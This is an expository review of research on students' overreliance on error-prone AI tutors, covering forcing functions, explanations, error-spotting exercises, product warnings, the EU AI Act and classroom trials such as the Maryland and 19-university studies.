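The second approach, making learners check the AI's answers, doesn't require anyone to know where the AI fails. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

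In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to click to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

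| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. By these rounded figures, they raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, so they would help on average only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. With a tutor that is right 90% of the time, people would get slightly fewer answers right. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

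People found the forcing functions more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not more mentally demanding. They liked and trusted the forcing functions slightly less, though not significantly so. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more, so a company that chooses features by user ratings could pick designs that leave users more prone to error in those cases.

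Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is true of the complete task of finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both parts right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But on finding the ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The people who enjoy effortful thinking were also the ones who liked the forcing functions significantly less. It is therefore too early to say that students who dislike effort would get nothing from answering first.

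Starting from someone else's answer can also do harm. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI May Harm More Than Help B-School Students, Study Shows* describes a study in which business students answered some questions themselves and corrected supplied answers to others, without knowing whether ChatGPT or another student had written them. They scored an average of 23 points out of 100 lower on the answers they corrected. They may have missed errors, or left in weak passages that they would never have written themselves. Students who write their own answer first avoid being limited by someone else's.

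Starting with the evidence instead of an AI's answer doesn't necessarily teach people to judge claims by themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise checking health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's answer first, another started with the evidence, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims using evidence cards and no AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The AI was always right, so participants could not learn from its mistakes that its answers needed checking. Evidence-first practice may be more useful with an AI that is sometimes wrong, but this study did not test that.

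Some tutoring already has students attempt a question before they get help from AI. In the school trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the chat opened automatically only after a student had answered a question wrongly. Students in the control group also had to attempt the question before receiving a hint, so the trial doesn't show how much the attempt contributed.

### Making the check easier

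In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice, because checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. They tested this with mazes. People had to pick the true exit from four options, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the exit the AI chose, while others also saw its route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

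Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones. In a small maze, people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the route. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") didn't help in mazes of any size, because they were hard to follow on the maze.

The other experiments more directly changed the reward for correct answers or the effort of checking. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

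These results fit the earlier checking rule. The highlighted route made checking easier, the colour change made errors almost impossible to miss, and the bonus gave people more to lose from a wrong answer. But the mazes were an ideal case, because every wrong route contained a visible mistake. An LLM's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no obvious fault, and the medical students who read misleading explanations mostly followed them. Learners therefore need a way to check an AI tutor's answer that doesn't depend on its explanation, such as substituting a number into an equation.

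### Exercises with planted errors

Teachers can also give students practice at finding an AI's mistakes. In the University of Toronto's *Spot the Error*, the teacher asks a chatbot a course question and picks an answer that mixes correct and incorrect material. Students then analyse and improve it. In the guide to the exercise, Moghaddam's *Spot The Error Activity* (2025), which comes from a linguistics course, students also connect the answer to a course concept and name a strategy for the next time they read AI-generated text. They get credit for completing the exercise, whether or not they find the errors.

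Neither page reports whether students became better at spotting errors elsewhere. There is good evidence that erroneous worked examples can help students learn a subject, but that is different from learning to judge a tutor. Because students who do the exercise know that the answer contains errors, they could become good at finding faults without learning to recognise a correct answer, and some might begin to see faults that aren't there.

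*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) proposes a better mix, in which students would repeatedly see AI output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason, and would judge it with independent means such as tests and documentation. The proposal is based on a review of other research and has not been tested as a course. Including correct answers would let a teacher measure how well students tell right answers from wrong ones, by counting both the right answers they reject and the wrong ones they accept.

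### AI literacy lessons

General lessons about AI are easier to fit into a timetable, but many don't cover how AI fails. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, nearly 60% of the coded activities involved little more than using a finished model or pressing buttons.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. The study measured students' behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about what they would do. But it tested only short-term effects, and the researchers don't expect two hours to produce lasting expertise.

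*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes lessons that exposed Greek high school students to the chatbot's hallucinations. It also describes questionnaires on attitudes to AI and anxiety about it. Changes in attitude wouldn't show whether students caught more errors.

In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students had a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before revising their ranking with a chatbot's help. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and didn't change for the other 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved.

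Without a comparison group, we can't tell what the lecture or the first attempt contributed. More students gained than lost, and the weakest students gained most. Some of that pattern is probably statistical, because students who do very badly on a first attempt have more room to improve.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians from Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three.

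Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the errors affected only those cases, the gap there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among the physicians who read the advice.

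The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from flawed advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so part of the gap could reflect the benefit of sound advice rather than the harm from flawed advice.

The physicians also had a time limit and no particular reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. The course may have taught them that ChatGPT could be wrong, and even how to check it, without making it worthwhile to check any given case.

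### A statistics tutor that combines the measures

A tutor could name its weak topics, ask the student for an attempt and offer a quick check. No experiment has tested all three together on students. The statistics tutor from the earlier example shows how they might work. It gets 6 of 15 conditional probability questions wrong and 4 of the other 85.

Suppose a student asks the tutor this question. A factory makes 1,000 phones, of which 50 are faulty. An inspection flags 80% of the faulty phones and 10% of the good ones. What is the chance that a flagged phone is faulty?

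The tutor first displays a notice: "This tutor often gets 'given that' questions wrong. Try the question yourself, then use the check below." Students can recognise the words "given that" even though many wouldn't recognise the question as conditional probability. The notice appears only on these questions, so students don't have to remember a lesson and decide where it applies, which is where Stringham and colleagues' participants went wrong.

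Suppose the student then enters 80% as the answer, and the tutor also gives 80%. Both have confused the chance that a flagged phone is faulty with the chance that a faulty phone gets flagged, which is a common mistake. Because they share the error, the student's attempt can't reveal it, and the agreement will make the student more confident.

The quick check asks the student to count the flagged phones. The inspection flags 40 of the 50 faulty phones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so 40 of the 135 flagged phones are faulty, or about 30%. The student needs only simple arithmetic and doesn't have to rely on the tutor's explanation. A person should write the check in advance, because an LLM that gets the question wrong may also write a flawed check.

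Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 70% of errors, and each error the student accepts adds 20 minutes of later study. On the weak topic, a check saves an average of 0.4 × 0.7 × 20 = 5.6 minutes, well above the two minutes it takes. On the other topics it saves only about 0.7 minutes. So the tutor should ask for a check on the 15 weak questions and make it optional elsewhere. Those 15 checks would take 30 minutes, find about four of the six errors and save about 84 minutes of study. The student would still miss the other two errors, and probably most of the four outside the weak topic.

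The student's attempt does little to expose those four wrong answers. If the student would get half of the other 85 questions right alone, the student's answers will differ from about 40 of the tutor's right answers and perhaps three of its wrong ones, so the tutor is wrong in only about 7% of disagreements. Asking for an attempt is worthwhile mainly because students learn from working on the problem and finding out why their answer was wrong.

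Of the attempt, the notice and the check, students are most likely to resist entering their own attempt. A student in a hurry can type any number to get past the box and will learn nothing from the attempt, though the notice and the check will still be there. The tutor could ask for one line of working instead, but that would take longer and annoy students who already know the topic.

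## Evidence from classrooms, interviews and products in use

Evidence from ordinary use is more realistic than evidence from experiments, but very little of it compares students who read about a tutor's errors with students who don't. In an experiment, everyone in the warned group gets the warning and an answer to judge, whereas in ordinary use students decide whether to open the tutor, often late at night with nobody else to ask. The company's designers decide what those students read about its errors.

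### What products tell students, and what the law requires

ChatGPT's notice, which Kıyak and colleagues tested on medical students, combines a general warning with an instruction to check important information. Blackboard's AVA, an assistant built into a platform that many universities use to run courses, takes two other approaches, according to its help page.

In the part called AI Playground, students chat with a general-purpose model. A blue banner above the chat begins "You are interacting with a third-party AI model" and ends with a request to "verify the accuracy of the output". The wording suits adults, but an eleven-year-old might not know what verifying an output means. The banner doesn't suggest how to check an answer, and the Playground doesn't automatically connect to the course content, the obvious thing to check it against.

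The other part of AVA answers messages that students send to their instructor. It replies only when it can answer confidently from course information that the student is allowed to see, such as a due date. Otherwise it tells the student that it has no reliable answer, and the instructor follows up. Students don't have to check the answers themselves, but this approach suits due dates much better than explanations, because the course site lists the right date but not why a student's proof fails.

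Blackboard also advises students to contact their instructor if a response doesn't look right. This helps only students who notice the problem, and most learners in the statistics chatbot experiment didn't notice the chatbot's errors.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a warning like any of these. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, so a provider could comply by having its tutor introduce itself as an AI without mentioning that it can be wrong.

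The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include software intended to evaluate what students have learned. A tutor that grades work may well fall under these rules, but one that only explains and gives hints probably doesn't. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Those instructions are for the school or university that deploys the system, so a teacher could have an error rate that the students don't see.

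### A law tutor over five rounds

A tutor that lecturers build for their own course can still make many errors. In 2023, criminal law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia tried SmartTest, a chatbot that lets educators supply the questions, model answers and instructions. An average of 35 students used it in each of five rounds, for up to ten minutes at a time. The University of Wollongong article *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, written by two of the researchers, reports the share of conversations with at least one piece of incorrect or misleading feedback.

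| Rounds | Type of question | Conversations with bad feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Short scenarios, such as whether the accused is guilty of theft | 40–54% |
| 4 and 5 | Short answers, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea | 6–27% |

The rate fell because the researchers switched to easier questions, so it isn't evidence that the tutor improved from round to round.

This error rate also looks worse than those for other tutors partly because it counts whole conversations. If a conversation contains ten comments, each with the same independent chance of an error, a rate of 50% per conversation means about 7% per comment, the same as Herklotz and colleagues found for their statistics tutor. But the rate per conversation may be more useful to students. Although both statements could describe the same tutor, "About half of all conversations with this tutor include a mistake"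 is a much stronger warning than "7 in 100 comments contain an error".

SmartTest sometimes confirmed a wrong answer and then gave the right one. A student who stopped reading at the confirmation would leave with the wrong answer. It also gave excellent feedback on one occasion and misleading feedback on another under identical conditions. A lecturer who tried a question once and got a good reply therefore couldn't assume that the students would too.

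The researchers later reran cases of poor feedback on newer models, including GPT-4.5 from 2025. The newer models weren't consistently better. This is a little surprising, because testing only on one model's failures should make other models look better by comparison. But GPT-4.5 is well behind current models, so we can't infer from this result how a law tutor would perform today.

In a survey after the last round, 76% of students preferred SmartTest to having no chance to practise the questions. Given a choice between immediate AI feedback and a human tutor's feedback after a day or more, 27% preferred the AI, nearly half preferred the tutor, and the rest didn't mind.

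These answers are consistent, since a student can reasonably think that a faulty tutor is better than no tutor but worse than a human one. But usage figures mostly reflect whether students prefer the product to no tutor, because few courses offer a human tutor for every practice question. Heavy use of SmartTest therefore does not show that students trust it.

The survey doesn't show whether students noticed the errors. Those who preferred to wait for a person may have noticed SmartTest making a mistake, or they may have just wanted a person to read their work.

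### Students who distrust AI and use it anyway

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* reports interviews with eight graduate computer science students who trusted AI less than people but turned to it more, and it helps explain this difference between trust and use. The students compared right and wrong explanations of electrical engineering, first without labels and then with labels showing whether a person or an AI had written each one. In one round the labels were swapped.

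The students already knew about hallucinations and thought AI was weak at mathematics. They also thought teaching assistants knew the subject and where students get stuck. But one student said of the assistants, "I don't want to bother them," and others worried about looking incompetent. A student who called AI "terrible at math" still used it because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Another said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

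A message that only lowers trust can easily leave such students' behaviour unchanged. Suppose a student expects a teaching assistant to be right 95% of the time, the AI 80%, and their own unaided work 40%. During the day, the teaching assistant is the best choice if the student dares to ask. At two in the morning, the student can only use the AI or work alone. If a warning lowers their estimate for the AI from 80% to 70%, that is still far above 40%, so they use the AI anyway.

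The researchers conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. That goes further than eight interviews can support, and it depends on what reliance means. The students described how often they turned to AI and which source they preferred, whereas in most of the experiments on warnings, reliance means accepting a particular answer. Low trust might lead a student to check everything a chatbot writes, even if the student uses it every night. The interviews are a good reason to doubt that warnings will reduce how often students use AI, but much weaker evidence that warnings can't affect which answers students accept.

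The researchers suggest that a tutor could make it easier for students to ask a person for help, for example by pointing out that many students struggle with the same idea and drafting a question to take to office hours. This addresses the embarrassment of asking, which an accuracy notice doesn't. They also suggest making the AI less accessible to students who seem to be using it to avoid people. That seems riskier, because a student who is stuck at two in the morning may then get no help.

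The students also said that citations would make them more willing to trust AI. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made people more confident even in wrong answers, and most people never opened one. So adding citations may increase these students' trust without getting many of them to check the sources.

### Correct solutions that pupils reject

Younger students may judge a solution by criteria other than correctness. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, studied Chinese junior-high students preparing for the *Zhongkao*, the senior high school entrance exam. The study began with interviews and demonstrations involving four students and one experienced teacher.

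The students rejected AI solutions that used methods outside their syllabus, even when the mathematics was correct. One student, whom the researchers call Mia, would abandon the session as soon as the AI introduced a concept she hadn't been taught. The teacher explained that exam marks can depend on presentation, such as notation and the order of a table, so a correct solution in the wrong form may be of little use.

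Mia's choice makes sense, though the measures in most experiments would count it as underreliance. She can't check an unfamiliar method, and she may not get credit for it in the exam. Telling her that the tutor is right 98% of the time wouldn't change her mind, since she isn't objecting to its accuracy. A more useful message would be about the method: "This solution uses cotangents, which your course hasn't covered. Here is one with similar triangles."

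The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong solution because its steps look like classwork, is more worrying. A general warning might make a student who judges solutions this way doubt unfamiliar ones even more, including correct ones.

Mia also had a better test, which was to check whether the AI had read the diagram correctly before she spent time on its explanation. The AI tools she used often misread diagrams, and a student can catch that error without being able to solve the problem.

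Time pressure also affected how the students used AI. They disliked having to answer a series of questions before seeing a solution, and often looked at the final answer first to decide whether the explanation was worth reading. Feng and colleagues think this can be a sensible way to find out where one's own work went wrong, though teachers might call it cheating. Checking the answer first also relies on what AI tutors do best, which is giving final answers. In Gupta and colleagues' algebra dialogues, the final answer was right much more often than the whole conversation was free of errors.

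The researchers then gave their own tutor to 12 students for 12 days. Both the interviews and the trial included very few students, and students preparing for a high-stakes exam may care more than others about approved methods. Still, one of the four interviewed students was scared that her teacher would mock her for asking a dumb question, much like the American graduate students who avoided their teaching assistants.

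### More right answers in practice, no more in the exam

Some trials compare students who have an AI tutor with students who don't. The best known is the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025. According to The Hechinger Report, which described a 2024 draft, nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades 9 to 11 took part in the autumn of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise maths in four 90-minute sessions with ChatGPT, a ChatGPT-based tutor or no AI. All the students then took a test on their own.

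| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

ChatGPT got half of the problems right. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time. The tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, so it made far fewer errors. It was also designed to give hints without revealing the answer. Because the two tools differed in both ways, the trial can't show how much of the harm came from ChatGPT's errors and how much from students copying its answers.

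The researchers mostly blame the copying, since many students simply asked for the answer. The tutor's results partly support this explanation. Few of its replies were wrong, and students who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as students with no AI, yet they did no better on the test. A correct answer can also do harm if the student would have learned more by struggling with the problem, and a notice about errors wouldn't prevent that.

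Students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those who had used ChatGPT didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. If students are warned only that the AI's answers may be wrong, they could check every answer, find them all correct, and still overestimate how much they had learned.

A university course showed a milder version of the same pattern. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) gave 148 discrete mathematics students a tutor called GPTutor, with half getting access one midterm earlier than the rest. While only that half had access, they scored 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) higher on homework. The two groups did not differ significantly on either of the next two exams.

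GPTutor had a chatbot and a separate tool that commented on proofs students had already written. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third exam, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier results. Use of the proof tool had no detectable link with exam scores. Chen and colleagues point out that struggling students may both use the chatbot more and score lower, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot caused the lower scores.

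Two coders read 80 chatbot sessions and found that the chatbot had followed its instructions to withhold answers every time, which rules out the explanation that it gave answers away. However, the coders' check covered only this, and a tutor that withholds the answer can still mislead a student with a false hint.

Many students hardly use the AI tutors they have. Asher and colleagues summarise Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and students engaged with it in 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Khanmigo raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy practice achieves without generative AI. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, which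 give a tutor little evidence of what the student is thinking. For most of these students, ignoring the tutor seems to have been a bigger problem than believing it too readily.

### The Maryland trial

In the autumn of 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). It ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the professors had selected.

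Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report on 2,379 undergraduates in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. A conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives a smaller drop in grades across all courses (0.29, not quite significant at the usual level). The estimated loss was more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college or didn't finish.

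However, only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. About 40% of those who opened it had only one session, and most courses had almost no use. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) argues that this low usage makes such large effects implausible.

A rough calculation supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their average change would be the average change for the whole class divided by 0.15. The table assumes that usage was also 15% in the sections of the same course.

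| Outcome | Average change, in standard deviations | Change needed among users |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 | −2.5 |
| Course page views | −0.37 | −2.5 |
| Days active on the site | −0.51 | −3.4 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 | −6.0 |

A fall of 2.5 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to below the first percentile. A few sessions with a chatbot couldn't plausibly cause that, however many errors it made.

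The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but didn't use it. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else differed between the classes. The university treats this result as a reason to introduce such tools more carefully. The result is at least as good a reason to doubt that the assistant caused the drop, because an assistant can't directly mislead students who never read its replies.

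Chance could well be the explanation. Random assignment works well with thousands of separate students, but the researchers assigned only 30 professors, each with their own grading habits and ways of using the course website. A few strict graders in one group could shift its average considerably. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but not between professors.

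The official assistant may also have had an indirect effect. Students had other AI tools, and having an assistant in the course may have led them to think that using AI was acceptable, so they might have done more of their work with ChatGPT. This is speculation, although the database students in Bo and colleagues' trial did say that their trust in a tutor depended on their instructor's approval. If it did happen, a notice inside the official assistant would have missed most of the students it was meant for.

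The students' requests are more informative than their grades. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Students who ask for a solution before attempting one have no answer of their own to compare it with, even if they have read a notice that the assistant can be wrong. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors were using it at the end of term.

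Provost Jennifer King Rice told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the university didn't have clear findings, and the university has put off a wider release. Her reading seems right, because the trial is poor evidence that having an assistant lowers students' grades. It is good evidence that students may ignore an assistant nobody asks them to use.

### When instructors design the AI themselves

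A much larger trial had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and operations. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce them immediately or a term later. Students took exams without AI, and the researchers compared each class's results with those from earlier years.

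Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations among students who had the tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement and satisfaction didn't change detectably. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small, but this is the strongest evidence so far that using AI in a course can improve how well students perform without it.

The trial also weakens the argument that giving students AI is harmful in itself. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, which few of Maryland's students had to do. That may explain part of the difference. But the instructors used 33 types of tool, including practice questions, role-play and help with finding course materials, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked.

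When the researchers asked students what they disliked about the tools and how to improve them, 10.5% of the 1,157 who answered suggested more accurate responses, and 4.0% worried about overreliance. More wanted extra or harder practice. The low figure for accuracy could mean that the tools were usually right or that students missed many of the errors. One student wrote that a tool built around the class content "increased my trust", which is reasonable if the content made the tool more accurate.

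Five of the classes used AI partly to teach students about AI. The researchers didn't separately test whether those lessons helped, so the trial, though large, provides no estimate of the effect of telling students about AI errors.

### Finding the effect of a notice in a real course

A trial that compares students with and without access to an AI tutor measures only the combined effect of several things. Right answers may teach students something, wrong answers may mislead them, and both may replace practice. A notice that the tutor can be wrong may also affect scores. If exam scores fall, the notice could have had no effect, or it could have prevented a larger fall.

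To find the effect of a notice, researchers would have to give every student the same tutor and randomly vary what it tells them about errors. Nagashima and colleagues did this in Tokyo classrooms, but with a tutor that made no mistakes. Doing it in a university course with a tutor that does make mistakes would require a surprisingly large number of students. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

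students needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Suppose a good notice raises exam scores by 0.1 standard deviations among students who use the tutor, and 15% of students use it. The average effect across everyone enrolled is only 0.015 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 71,000 students per group to detect it. If the researchers instead randomise students when they first open the tutor, and compare only those students, 1,600 per group is enough. At the same rate of use, they would still need to enrol more than 21,000 students in total to get that many users.

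Reliance is easier to study than exam scores because researchers can observe it whenever the tutor gives a wrong reply. Experts could mark the tutor's replies in a sample of real conversations as right or wrong, and researchers could then see whether students repeated the mistakes in their next step. They would also have to count the correct replies that students rejected. This would avoid planting errors in a course that students are taking for credit, and a company with a popular tutor already has most of the conversations it would need.
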